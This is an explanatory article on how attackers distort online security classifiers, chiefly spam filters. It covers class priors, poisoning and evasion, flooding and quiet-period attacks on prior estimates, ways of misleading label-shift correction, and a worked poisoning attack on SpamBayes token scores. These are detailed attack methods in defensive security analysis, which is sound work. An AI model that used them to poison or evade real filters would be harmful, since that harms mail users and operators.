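# How attackers distort online classifiers: class priors, class distributions and performance under attack

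## What an online classifier learns and what an attacker can change

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns items to classes after training on examples whose classes are known. Much security software, including spam filters, network intrusion detectors and malware scanners, uses two-class classifiers to separate malicious items from legitimate ones. These classifiers make two kinds of error, false alarms (legitimate items marked as malicious) and misses (malicious items let through as legitimate).

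Spam, attack traffic and malware change from month to month, so a classifier that trains only once becomes less accurate. Operators therefore keep updating it on data from daily use, either item by item or by periodic retraining, which makes it an online learner. Some of those data come from attackers, who can thereby influence what the classifier learns. Poisoning means changing a classifier by altering its training data or labels. In evasion, the attacker alters an item until the classifier misjudges it, without changing the classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first poisoning attacks to research on worm detection in 2006 and spam filtering in 2008.

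The running example is a company's spam filter. The mail server receives 10,000 messages a week, half of them spam, and every Sunday the filter retrains on the mail received.

### Priors, class distributions and the decision rule

The filter reduces each message to a list of features x, such as which words occur in it. Each message also has a class Y, either legitimate (L) or malicious (M). The joint distribution of features and classes factors into two parts:

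p(X,Y) = p(Y) p(X|Y)

The class prior p(Y) is the share of all messages that belongs to a class. The class distribution p(X|Y) describes how features vary among messages of one class. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) separates the two in its evaluation framework because an attack may change either one without the other.

A simple filter estimates the class priors and class distributions by counting. If the training mail holds n(M) spam messages and n(L) legitimate ones, the estimated share of spam is π = n(M) / (n(M) + n(L)). If the word "invoice" occurs in 300 of 5,000 spam messages, the filter estimates its frequency in spam at 6%. Each new message labelled as spam therefore changes both the spam count and the counts of the words it contains.

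Bayes' rule combines the two parts into the probability that a message with features x is spam:

p(M|x) = π p(x|M) / (π p(x|M) + (1 − π) p(x|L))

The filter still has to turn this probability into a decision, and the two errors rarely cost the same. Losing a customer's order is worse than seeing one more advertisement. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general principle: choose the class with the lowest expected cost. Let a false alarm cost F, a miss cost C, and a correct decision nothing. Blocking the message then has expected cost F · p(L|x), and delivering it has expected cost C · p(M|x). Blocking is optimal when the former is no greater than the latter, that is, when

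p(M|x) ≥ F / (F + C)

Substituting Bayes' rule and rearranging gives the same condition in terms of the features:

p(x|M) / p(x|L) ≥ (F / C) · (1 − π) / π

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the message is of spam than of legitimate mail. The right side is a threshold that depends only on the costs and the prior. (If correct decisions also carry costs, each error cost in the formula becomes the excess over the cost of deciding correctly.)

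Suppose the company counts a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss, so that the filter should block a message only when its probability of being spam reaches 90%. If half the mail is spam, the likelihood ratio must reach 9, so the filter delivers a message with a ratio of 5, which has a spam probability of 83%. If the estimated share of spam then rises to 80% and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 2.25, the computed probability for the same message rises to 95%, and the filter blocks it. Elkan proves the general relation, which in terms of odds is that when only the prior changes, the odds that an item is malicious change by the same factor as the prior odds. Here both grow fourfold. The change in the prior moves the cut-off but doesn't alter the order of messages from least to most suspicious.

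Blocking the message is right if the real share of spam has also risen to 80%, but if only the estimate has changed and the real share is still one half, the filter now blocks mail it should deliver.

Many classifiers do not estimate class priors and class distributions separately. According to NIST, most predictive models learn only a boundary between the classes. Logistic regression and support vector machines work this way. The balance of the training data can still affect such learners. Elkan reports that when all classes but one are rare, the decision-tree program C4.5 often prunes its tree to a single node that assigns every item to the common class. The factorisation into priors and class distributions therefore remains a good description of the information in the training data, even for a program that never computes a prior.

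### Updating, and where the labels come from

The attacker's share of the training data depends on how much old mail the operator keeps. If an attacker wrote 500 of last week's 10,000 messages and the filter trains on that week alone, the attacker controls 5% of the training set. If the filter also trains on the previous year's archive of 520,000 messages, the share drops below 0.1%, but the filter then adapts slowly to new kinds of spam. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) covers both cases with a model in which a classifier periodically retrains on some or all of the accumulated data.

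Retraining needs labels as well as messages, and in many mail systems the labels come from users who press a "spam" button. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) doubt that users of a filter serving one person or a small office would mislabel mail on purpose, so an attacker would have to trick them. They consider it much easier to trick users into labelling a message as spam than as legitimate, because users will readily report a garbled message with spam-like elements, even if it advertises nothing, but will seldom mark real spam as legitimate. Public webmail is different because some account holders may be malicious and mislabel messages deliberately.

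Analysts are a more expensive source of labels. They classify a sample by hand, or run a suspicious program on a test system and watch what it does. According to Barreno and colleagues, when labelling is done carefully by hand, it can be safe to assume that the attacker does not choose the label, although the attacker may still choose the item. Operators can also buy or share labels through outside feeds, such as lists of known malicious addresses or files. This saves labour, but an error in a feed reaches every classifier that trains on it.

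The cheapest way to label new data is to use the classifier's own verdicts, a practice known as self-training. DroidEvolver, which detects Android malware, labels new apps with an ensemble of online learners and so avoids labelling costs after its initial training. But a wrong verdict then becomes a training label, which makes the same mistake more likely next time. *ADAPT* (2025) treats this "self-poisoning" as a central problem of self-training and tries to limit it, partly with a regularisation technique that brings the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy. Self-poisoning can happen without an attacker, but an attacker who can cause wrong verdicts can exploit it.

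A network detector that Huang and colleagues attacked has a related weakness, although it uses no labels. It learns what normal traffic looks like from the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever the current version flagged as anomalous. Attack traffic that escaped detection therefore stays in the data used to define normal traffic for the following week.

### The stationarity assumption

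Before deployment, designers usually estimate a classifier's performance by cross-validation. They divide the labelled data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat until each part has served once as the test set, and average the results. The procedure gives a sound estimate of design-time accuracy, provided that later data resemble the data in hand. This proviso is the stationarity assumption. In the notation of Biggio and colleagues, where "tr" marks training data, "ts" the data that the classifier will judge, and D the data collected at design time, it reads:

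p_tr(Y) = p_ts(Y) = p_D(Y) and p_tr(X|Y) = p_ts(X|Y) = p_D(X|Y)

Training also relies on this assumption. A learning algorithm minimises error on the training set because it cannot yet measure error on future data, and this works only if both sets of data follow the same distribution.

An attacker can benefit from making the training distribution, p_tr, differ from the distribution the filter meets in use, p_ts. A spammer who rewrites messages to get past the filter changes p_ts, and one who plants messages in the training mail changes p_tr. Repeating cross-validation on the contaminated data may not reveal the problem, because the random split puts planted messages in both the training and test parts. The filter may then score well in cross-validation but badly on the next week's genuine mail.

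Theory suggests that a small amount of contamination can keep a learner from meeting a demanding accuracy target. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Kearns and Li for an attacker who has arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples. In general, the attacker can prevent the learner from reaching an error rate of at most ε if β ≥ ε / (1 + ε). For a target of 1% error, control over just under 1% of the examples is enough. This is a worst-case bound within one formal model of learning, and not every practical system fits that model.

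### A taxonomy of attacks

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks along three independent axes. The first is influence. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack exploits weaknesses in a trained classifier. The second is the kind of harm. An integrity attack causes misses, which let malicious items in, while an availability attack makes the system unusable, usually through false alarms. The third is specificity, which ranges from attacks aimed at one particular item to indiscriminate attacks, where any error in a broad class serves the attacker.

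In a causative integrity attack on a spam filter, a spammer influences the filter's training so that it later lets spam through. For example, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless mail that says "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages look identical to a filter that records only which words occur, so if it trains on the decoys as legitimate mail, the advertisement will later look legitimate too. The filter must retrain on the decoys before the campaign starts, and words that strongly indicate spam are hard to make look legitimate this way.

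A causative availability attack uses the opposite label. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary business vocabulary, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues built such attacks against SpamBayes, an open-source filter. They suggest that a spammer might want users who keep losing mail to switch the filter off and see the spammer's advertisements again, or that a merchant might want a competitor to miss orders.

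Spammers commonly carry out exploratory integrity attacks by using misspellings and synonyms to evade the filter. Exploratory availability attacks are rarer, probably because an attacker with no influence over training usually has easier ways to cause a denial of service. In one hypothetical case, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a large campaign, and the resulting bounces, vacation replies and angry answers bury the victim's real mail.

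Later work has kept the scheme and adjusted the definitions. Huang and colleagues define an availability attack as one that causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively unusable. They also add privacy attacks, which extract confidential information from the classifier. NIST still sorts attackers' goals under availability, integrity and privacy. In practice, an attack on an online learner can be both exploratory and causative. For example, a disguised spam message that evades the filter on Friday is part of the training data by Sunday, with whatever label it was given.

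### What the attacker can distort, and by what means

The filter estimates three quantities in the decision rule from data, and an attacker can target each of them. Raising the estimated prior of malicious items lowers the threshold and causes false alarms for all kinds of legitimate items, while lowering the prior causes misses. Distorting the malicious class distribution has more selective effects. If ordinary words become common in the training spam, legitimate mail that contains them becomes suspect. If irrelevant features crowd out those of the real attack, the attack becomes harder to recognise. An attacker can also stretch the legitimate class distribution until it covers malicious content, which causes misses, or narrow it until unusual but legitimate mail falls outside it, which causes false alarms. The operator sets the error costs F and C, so training data do not affect them.

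An attacker can change these quantities by supplying data, labels or both. NIST treats control over the labels of poisoned items as a separate capability, which an attacker is assumed to have in regular poisoning but lacks in clean-label poisoning. The limits on data depend on the application. Huang and colleagues contrast a spammer, who can write any message but insert only a limited number, with an attacker on a busy network, who can add some traffic to every time slice but cannot control all the traffic in any slice. They also observe that outsiders can usually create only malicious items.

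With correct labels, such an outsider can shift the prior and the malicious class distribution but cannot directly change the legitimate one. The watch-seller's decoys get around this restriction because they are harmless, so correct labels place them in the legitimate class. A false label can change all three at once. Relabelling 500 of the company's 5,000 weekly spam messages as legitimate cuts the estimated share of spam from 50% to 45%, removes those messages from the malicious class and adds their words to the legitimate class.

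All of these quantities also change without an attacker. Advertisers send more email in December, and a company that opens an office in Lisbon starts to receive legitimate mail in Portuguese. Such concept drift calls for retraining, because the new data are a fair sample of what will come next. During an attack, however, retraining lets the attacker's data distort the classifier. A designer cannot distinguish drift from an attack by counts alone, since a jump in the share of spam from 50% to 80% looks the same whether the season or a campaign against the filter caused it. Unlike drift, an attack can be designed with the classifier in mind and dropped as soon as the filter has retrained. Biggio and colleagues explain that the usual test for drift is how quickly a classifier recovers after a change, whereas a security evaluation looks for the most damaging attacks before deployment. A designer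 who expects both can let the untouched data drift over time and define the attack relative to them at each date.

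## How attackers shift the estimated share of malicious items

An attacker can move the decision threshold by distorting the learner's estimate of the class prior. How far the threshold moves and how long the shift lasts depend first on how the learner makes that estimate.

### Counting, windows and forgetting

The simplest estimate is the share of malicious labels among all labels so far. If a filter has received 365,000 messages in a year and 10% of them were malicious, 800 extra malicious messages raise the estimate only to 10.2%.

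A sliding window counts only the most recent labels. Suppose a window of 2,000 messages contains 800 malicious ones from an attacker, and 10% of the other 1,200 are malicious. The estimated malicious share is then 46%, and the attack affects it until newer messages have pushed all 800 out of the window.

Exponential forgetting lets old labels fade gradually. After each label the learner computes

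π ← (1 − a)π + a·y

where y is 1 for a malicious item and 0 for a legitimate one, and the step a is a small number such as 0.001. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) estimates class shares with a moving average of this form, updated once per batch of training examples.

Let an attacker inject a fraction f of the stream, all of it labelled malicious, and let p be the share of malicious items in the rest. The average label is then f + (1 − f)p, and the estimate moves towards that value. Starting from π₀, its expected value after n items is

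πₙ = π* + (1 − a)ⁿ (π₀ − π*), where π* = f + (1 − f)p

The estimate has covered half the distance when (1 − a)ⁿ = 1/2, which takes about ln 2 / a items, or 693 items for a = 0.001 and 69 for a = 0.01. The step affects how fast the estimate shifts, but not where it ends up. A larger step also makes the estimate noisier. At a true share of 10%, its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points for a = 0.001 and 2.1 points for a = 0.01.

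In an intrusion-detection example, Biggio and colleagues cap the injected share of the training data at one half, because they consider it unrealistic for an attacker to control most of the data. With f = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the forgetting estimate would settle at 55%.

### A flood and a quiet period

This example uses invented numbers. A filter gives each message one score x. Scores are normally distributed with variance 1, with a mean of 0 for legitimate messages and 3 for malicious ones. The filter starts with both distributions and never updates them, so only the prior can change. A false alarm and a miss count as equally bad. On an ordinary day, 900 legitimate and 100 malicious messages arrive.

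The likelihood ratio for these two distributions is exp(3x − 4.5). Setting it equal to (1 − π)/π and solving for x gives the score at which the filter starts to block:

t = 1.5 + ln((1 − π)/π) / 3

At π = 0.1, the threshold is 2.23. The filter blocks 1.3% of legitimate messages, about 12 a day, and misses 22% of malicious ones, about 22 a day.

Now an attacker sends 800 additional messages a day, all correctly labeled and so blatantly malicious that they score far above any plausible threshold. Half of the day's 1,800 messages are now malicious, so a filter that counts that day's labels sets π to 0.5 and the threshold to 1.5. The false alarm rate rises to 6.7%, or 60 lost legitimate messages a day. The attack works without false labels and without any of the 800 messages being delivered. Precision and recall, two common measures of detection quality, both rise during the flood because the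 added messages are so easy to catch.

With exponential forgetting and a = 0.001, the estimated share of malicious items reaches 43% after one day of the flood, and false alarms reach 5.6%. If the flood then stops, the estimate is still 22% a day later.

The attacker can also lower the estimate by sending nothing. If all malicious mail stops, a forgetting estimate falls from 10% to 1% after ln 10 / a items. With a = 0.001, this takes about 2,300 legitimate messages, or two and a half days. At π = 0.01 the threshold is 3.03, slightly above the average malicious score, so when the attacker returns, the filter misses about 51% of malicious messages instead of 22%.

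A single attacker can create a flood, but a quiet period works only if that attacker, or a coordinated group, sends most of the malicious traffic. In the illustration, the attacker gives up about 57 messages that would have reached their recipients during the pause, and gains at most 29 extra deliveries per hundred messages sent afterwards. The pause therefore produces a net gain only if the attacker can send about 200 messages before the estimate recovers. If labels arrive immediately, half the gap closes within 693 messages of mixed traffic, of which only about 70 are malicious at the usual rate. If the filter retrains weekly, the attacker has a week to send the messages. The threshold of 200 does not apply to a spammer who can postpone a campaign without loss, because the pause then sacrifices no deliveries.

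### When the changed estimate is right

Whether the threshold of 1.5 is a mistake depends on the flood's score distribution and whether the flood is still running. If the 800 extra messages have the same score distribution as ordinary malicious mail and keep coming, the new threshold is the best one for the current traffic, with about 120 errors a day compared with 211 at the old threshold. However, legitimate senders lose 60 messages instead of 12, so an attacker who wants to disrupt the company's mail succeeds even though the filter is minimising total errors.

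When the flood consists of blatant messages, the 50% estimate is accurate, but the threshold is wrong from the first day. The filter would catch the flood at either threshold, so the choice of threshold affects only the other 1,000 messages, of which 10% are malicious, as before. On those messages, the threshold of 1.5 causes 67 errors a day instead of 34. The error arises because the formula treats all 900 malicious messages as draws from the distribution centred on 3. Once the flood stops, the estimate is also out of date, and the excess false alarms continue until the flood no longer affects it.

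The low estimate is correct during a quiet period. At π = 0.01 the filter blocks about one legitimate message a day, which is what an operator would want if the attacker never came back. The estimate becomes outdated on the day the attacker returns, so a test against current traffic just before then would reveal no problem.

### Where classifiers store the prior

Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class, stores the prior explicitly as a pair of class counts. In logistic regression, the prior is part of the intercept, because the log-odds of the malicious class equal the log-likelihood ratio plus ln(π/(1 − π)). In the illustration, the fitted log-odds are 3x − 6.70 at a prior of 10% and 3x − 4.50 at 50%. A decision tree stores the prior in its leaves. If a leaf holds 30 malicious and 70 legitimate training items, the tree gives new items that reach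 it a 30% probability of being malicious. With nine times as many malicious items throughout the training set, the leaf would hold 270 malicious and 70 legitimate items, and the probability would be 79%.

In logistic regression and trees, an attacker can shift the prior this way only by adding items that resemble the malicious items already in the training data, such as ordinary spam. In a tree, a flood of blatantly malicious items lands in leaves that are already almost purely malicious, so the leaf with 30 and 70 items doesn't change. Logistic regression also barely changes, because items far on the correct side of the boundary contribute almost nothing to the fit. A learner that keeps an explicit count, by contrast, responds to any item labeled malicious.

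A detector that compares the likelihood ratio with a fixed threshold avoids this problem. Biggio and colleagues study an identity check that combines fingerprint and face scores in this way, and note that changes in the class priors are irrelevant to it. The choice of threshold still reflects an assumption about the prior. When false positives and false negatives are equally serious, a threshold of 9 is optimal only if 10% of items are malicious.

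Retuning the threshold can make a filter vulnerable to flooding again. Suppose the threshold is set to flag only the top-scoring 10% of messages because analysts can't inspect more. On a day when 800 of 1,800 messages are blatant, the blatant ones fill all 180 places and the 100 ordinary malicious messages get through. In a filter that counts labels, the same flood causes false alarms instead.

Class rebalancing fixes π at 0.5 during training, however many malicious items arrive. The learner either draws equally many examples from each class or gives both classes equal total weight. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, recommend balanced training data if the designer knows nothing about later class shares and can choose how many examples of each class to label. But the classifier's outputs then reflect a stream in which half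 of all items are malicious. Without a further correction, the filter in the illustration would permanently use the threshold of 1.5 and have the same false-alarm rate that the flood produced.

A further step is to convert the classifier's outputs to the current prior. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) does this by continually training a classifier on class-balanced batches drawn from all labelled data so far, then reweighting its outputs by an estimate of the current class shares. An attacker who can shift that estimate can still shift the decisions. Rebalancing also doesn't protect the class distributions, because the learner still draws from the day's malicious examples, and after the flood eight ninths of those are blatant messages.

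### Correcting the prior without labels

Labels often arrive late or not at all, so several methods estimate the new prior from unlabelled traffic. They assume label shift, meaning the class prior changes but the class distributions do not. Under label shift, an uncorrected classifier's probabilities lean towards the prior in its training data. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* (2026) treats this bias as one possible cause of confident but wrong predictions.

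Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from a standard formula for the case where the new prior is known. Multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

p_new(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x) · p_new(y) / p_old(y)

This extends the odds rule from the previous section to any number of classes.

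If the new prior is unknown, they estimate it with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for data with missing parts, here the labels. The procedure starts with the old prior. It corrects each new item's probability with the formula, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. No round lowers the likelihood of the new data. The classifier needs no retraining, but its original probabilities have to be reasonably accurate.

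In a test on artificial data, Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on equal class shares and applied it to data in which one class made up only 10%. The EM estimate of that share was 14.7%. Correcting the network's outputs raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share. On three medical data sets with a true share of 20%, the estimates were 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%, and accuracy rose by 8.9, 0.7 and 7.7 points. When the shares had not changed, correction reduced accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend running a likelihood-ratio test first and correcting only if it finds a significant change. On the artificial data, the test detected every real change and gave no false alarms.

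An older method, which served as their comparison, needs only the classifier's decisions. Let d be the detection rate (the share of malicious items that the classifier flags) and r the false-alarm rate, both measured on labelled data at design time. If the class distributions stay fixed, both rates stay fixed too, and the share s of new traffic that the classifier flags is

s = πd + (1 − π)r

Solving for the prior gives

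π = (s − r) / (d − r)

Lipton and colleagues developed this idea for many classes and called it black-box shift estimation. They proved that the estimate converges to the true class shares as the data grow, even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate. The proof assumes that label shift holds, that the training data contain every class that occurs later, and that the classifier's error rates distinguish the classes. With two classes, the last condition means that d and r must differ.

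In the illustration, d is 77.9% and r is 1.3%. On an ordinary day the filter flags 8.9% of messages, and the formula correctly returns 10%. If the malicious share rises to 50% and the score distributions stay the same, the filter flags 39.6% and the formula returns 50%. With 1,000 messages, the standard error at a true share of 10% is about 1.2 points. A weaker detector would give a noisier estimate, because the formula divides sampling error by d − r, which would be smaller. Lipton and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a changing stream as with forgetting, since a longer trailing window reduces the error but makes the estimate less current.

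### How attackers mislead the correction

Evasion breaks the assumption behind these methods, since rewritten spam no longer follows the class distribution from design time. Let d′ be the detection rate that the filter now achieves. The operator, who still uses d, obtains on average

π̂ = p · (d′ − r) / (d − r)

where p is the true share. Whenever evasion lowers detection, the estimate is too low.

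Suppose spammers rewrite their messages so that malicious scores average 2 instead of 3. At the threshold of 2.23, detection falls from 78% to 41%, and the formula estimates the malicious share at 5.2%, although the true share is still 10%. The correction then raises the threshold to 2.47, and detection falls further, to 32%. An operator who knew the new score distribution would have lowered the threshold to 2.10 instead.

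If evasion succeeds completely, every item the filter flags is a false alarm. These false alarms make up 0.9 · 1.3% of all traffic, which is less than r, so the estimated malicious share is slightly negative. Lipton and colleagues set negative class weights to zero because a negative weight would reward errors during retraining. A spam filter retrained with zero weight on the malicious class blocks nothing.

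Blatant messages cause the opposite error. In the flood, the filter catches all 800 extra messages instead of the 78% built into the formula. It flags 49.4% of the traffic, and the formula gives a prior of 63% when the true prior is 50%. The threshold falls to 1.32 and false alarms reach 9.3%, compared with 6.7% when the filter counted correct labels. EM estimates are also too low under evasion and too high in a blatant flood, because they rely on the same fixed class distributions.

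One safeguard is to test whether label shift can explain the new data. Lipton and colleagues propose reweighting the training items by the estimated class shares and comparing their features with those of the new items. If label shift holds, any remaining difference should be about as large as sampling error. In the evasion example, the estimated mixture predicts a mean score of 0.155, while the real mean is 0.200. In a simple comparison of means, this gap would reach two standard errors only after about 2,700 messages, so the filter could run for nearly three days on the wrong threshold. A richer set of features might reveal the change sooner, unless the attacker has imitated those too.

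Another approach allows for limited changes within a class. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* divides each class into subclasses and assumes that only their shares change. In the flood example, a subclass of blatant spam could account for the 800 messages without changing the odds for ambiguous mail. This requires training data that already contain such a subclass, so the model would not cover a new evasion technique.

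Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, gives the most direct analysis of contaminated data. The result covers maximum-likelihood estimates, the kind that EM computes. Suppose a share λ of the new items comes from an arbitrary foreign distribution, and the classifier's original probabilities are exact. With k classes and n items, the error of the estimated class shares, summed over the classes, satisfies

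c · (error)² ≤ λ + (k ln(n/k) + ξ) / n

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ), where the constant c depends on how well the class distributions separate. The bound holds whatever the foreign items look like. For two classes and 10,000 messages, k ln(n/k)/n is about 0.0017, so contamination starts to dominate the bound at around 17 messages. Because the bound applies to the squared error, 1% contamination allows an error of up to 0.1/√c.

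The estimator is limited for security use because it estimates class shares only among the uncontaminated items. If spammers rewrite every malicious message, all the malicious mail counts as contamination, and the malicious share being estimated is zero. The model also assumes that the contaminating items are independent of the other data. Lecestre leaves the stronger case, where an adversary chooses the contamination, to future work.

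### Tracking a moving prior

*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that most correction methods assume a whole batch of new data is available, while the prior in a live stream may change all the time. For unlabelled streams, the method of Baby and colleagues derives a very noisy estimate of the prior from each item by inverting the table of design-time error rates. It averages these estimates over stretches in which the prior changes little and uses the average to reweight the outputs of a fixed classifier.

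Their guarantee concerns dynamic regret, the total extra loss compared with a classifier that uses the true prior in every round. Over T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors and a term of order √T, the expected regret grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3) · V^(1/3), where V is the sum of all changes in the class shares. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. One jump from 10% to 50% adds 0.8 to V, because both shares change by 0.4. Occasional floods therefore add little to the average loss over a long run. If an attacker moves the prior by a fixed amount in every round, V grows in proportion to T, and the average extra loss need not shrink as T increases. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) had already given a guarantee in terms of V, but it updated the classifier's parameters instead of reweighting its outputs.

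In experiments, adapting a classifier to changing class shares recovers some, but not all, of the lost accuracy. In one test by Baby and colleagues, classifiers received ten unlabelled images in each of 1,000 rounds while the class shares switched at random. On the CIFAR-10 image collection, the error rate was 16% without adaptation, 10% with their method, and 5.4% for a classifier given the true class shares. Hu (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, adapts EM to streaming data and reports estimates up to 12% closer to the true class shares than those of earlier methods, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. However, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes current ways of adjusting a classifier to new class shares as ineffective and their results as non-robust.

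The guarantees for online tracking all assume fixed class distributions, so they cover floods of ordinary-looking spam and quiet periods but not evasion. Research on a related technique, test-time adaptation, suggests how an attacker might exploit unlabelled updates. In test-time adaptation, a model updates its own parameters on the unlabelled items it is classifying. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports that an attacker who manipulates some items in a batch can change the predictions for others in the same batch. Its attack aims to misclassify only items that carry a chosen trigger while keeping the overall distribution of predictions close to normal, so monitoring only the flagged share could miss it. Label-shift correction changes only the class weights, but it relies on the same kind of unlabelled stream.

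### Fixing or bounding the prior

The simplest defence is to stop estimating the prior from the stream. The operator sets it once, from a period believed to be free of attacks, and changes it only deliberately. Neither a flood nor a quiet period can then move the threshold. A less rigid version lets the estimate move between a lower and an upper limit. Baby and colleagues use a lower limit on the estimated class shares in their theory for labelled streams, but they use it to keep the retraining weights finite, and they left it out of their experiments.

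The min-max rule, which Saerens and colleagues mention as an alternative to estimation, chooses the threshold that is best for the least favourable prior. In the illustration, that prior is 50% and the threshold is 1.5. The error rate is then 6.7% at every prior, so no change in the malicious share can raise it. But even on days without an attack, the operator has the same false-alarm rate that the attacker had to send 800 messages a day to cause.

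The table compares these policies in the illustration. The third and fourth columns show the worst result of each attack, and the last shows the result if the malicious share actually rises to 50% and remains there while the score distributions stay the same.

| Policy for the prior | Overall error, ordinary day | False alarms after the flood | Misses after the quiet period | Overall error if the true share rises to 50% |
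|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the estimate | 3.4% | 6.7% | 51% | 6.7% |
| Keep it between 5% and 20% | 3.4% | 2.5% | 30% | 8.7% |
| Fix it at 10% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 22% | 11.7% |
| Min-max (fix it at 50%) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Fixing the prior at 10% protects the filter completely from both attacks, but when the true share rises to 50%, its error rate is almost twice that of a filter that updates its prior. If the true share instead falls permanently to 1%, the error is smaller in absolute terms. The fixed threshold then gives an error rate of 1.5% instead of 0.6%, mostly because it still blocks about 1.3% of legitimate mail to catch spam that has largely disappeared.

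Designers can also train the classifier for a range of priors. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* presents a method that trains against the worst class shares within a chosen distance of those in the training data. A distance of zero gives ordinary training, while an unlimited distance puts all the weight on the class the model handles worst. On the ImageNet image dataset, the method reduced the baseline's error under such adverse class shares by roughly 2.5% or more. The distance serves the same purpose as the upper and lower limits in the table, and the operator must choose it before knowing how far the real prior will move.

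Analysts can help decide when the limits should change by classifying a random sample of messages by hand. With 400 messages and a malicious share of 10%, the standard error is 1.5 points, and evasion doesn't bias the estimate as long as the analysts recognise the rewritten spam. The sample would quickly show a lasting rise to 50%, but it would also show 50% during a flood, so the analysts have to check whether the new malicious messages resemble the old ones before they let the threshold move.

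## How honestly labelled attack data distort the malicious class

A flood of malicious items changes the class prior even if the new items look like the old ones. If the new items look different, they also change the malicious class distribution, p(X|M), and the attacker may need far fewer of them. Spam padded with business vocabulary, the earlier example of a causative availability attack, changes p(X|M) this way even though it is correctly labelled.

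Suppose the attacker supplies a share λ of the malicious training items, with features distributed as p_A(x). A learner that counts features then estimates

p̂(x|M) = (1 − λ) p(x|M) + λ p_A(x)

Suppose the word "tender" occurs in 10 of the company's 5,000 spam messages, or 0.2%. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain it, λ is only 2%, but the word's frequency in spam rises to 2.2%, eleven times its previous value. The frequencies of words that spammers seldom use are easy to shift because a few planted occurrences can outnumber the genuine ones. The estimated share of spam rises only from 50% to 50.5%.

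Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tested this kind of attack on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They let the attacker write any message body but not the headers, and assumed that every attack message enters the training data as spam. This condition holds for organisations that train on all their mail and for those that label it by hand, so careful labelling does not prevent the attack. Barreno (2008) adds in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* that only the most sophisticated users could be expected to recognise which spam messages might damage a filter.

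### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message, including its header, into tokens, most of which are words. For each token w it counts the spam and legitimate training messages that contain it, n_w(M) and n_w(L), and computes a raw score:

P(w) = [n_w(M) / n(M)] / [n_w(M) / n(M) + n_w(L) / n(L)]

A score near 1 indicates spam, and a score near 0 indicates legitimate mail. The formula divides each count by the size of its class, so the class prior does not affect the score. If the company receives twice as much spam with the same mix of words, n_w(M) and n(M) both double and the score stays the same. The score equals the probability that a message containing w would be spam if half of all mail were spam.

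The table gives raw scores for four invented words before and after an attacker adds 101 spam messages to a training set of 5,000 messages per class. Before the attack, each word appears ten times as often in legitimate mail as in spam.

| Word | Legitimate messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common, in every attack message | 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
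| Common, in every attack message | 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Rare, in every attack message | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Common, in no attack message | 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

After the attack, the common word's score is (111/5,101) / (111/5,101 + 100/5,000) = 0.52. The word used to be good evidence of legitimate mail and is now almost no evidence either way. The rare word has become strong evidence of spam. The score of the word that the attacker left out falls slightly, from 0.091 to 0.089, because the spam class now has more messages but no more of them contain that word.

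Next, SpamBayes smooths the raw score, so that a token seen only once or twice cannot count as near-certain evidence. It mixes in a default value b with a weight s:

f(w) = (s·b + n_w · P(w)) / (s + n_w)

Here n_w is the number of training messages of either class that contain the token. With b = 0.5 and s = 1, the rare word starts at 0.125 instead of 0.09, while the common word hardly changes. Smoothing gives little protection against the attack because the planted messages also increase n_w, and the rare word still ends at 0.91.

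To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes at most 150 of its tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any token that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the remaining n scores by Fisher's method, a statistical procedure for pooling independent significance tests:

H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln f(w))

S = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

The function χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. If most tokens score near 1, the logarithms in H are close to zero, H is close to 1 and S is close to 0, so the message score I is close to 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if I is at most 0.15, spam if I exceeds 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

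A short message might contain five common and five rare words of the kind in the table, and no other informative tokens. Before the attack, all ten words have a raw score of 0.09, and without smoothing the message's score I is 0.0002. After the attack, the common words fall into the range of scores that SpamBayes ignores. The five rare words score 0.91 each and raise I to 0.996, so the filter marks the message as spam.

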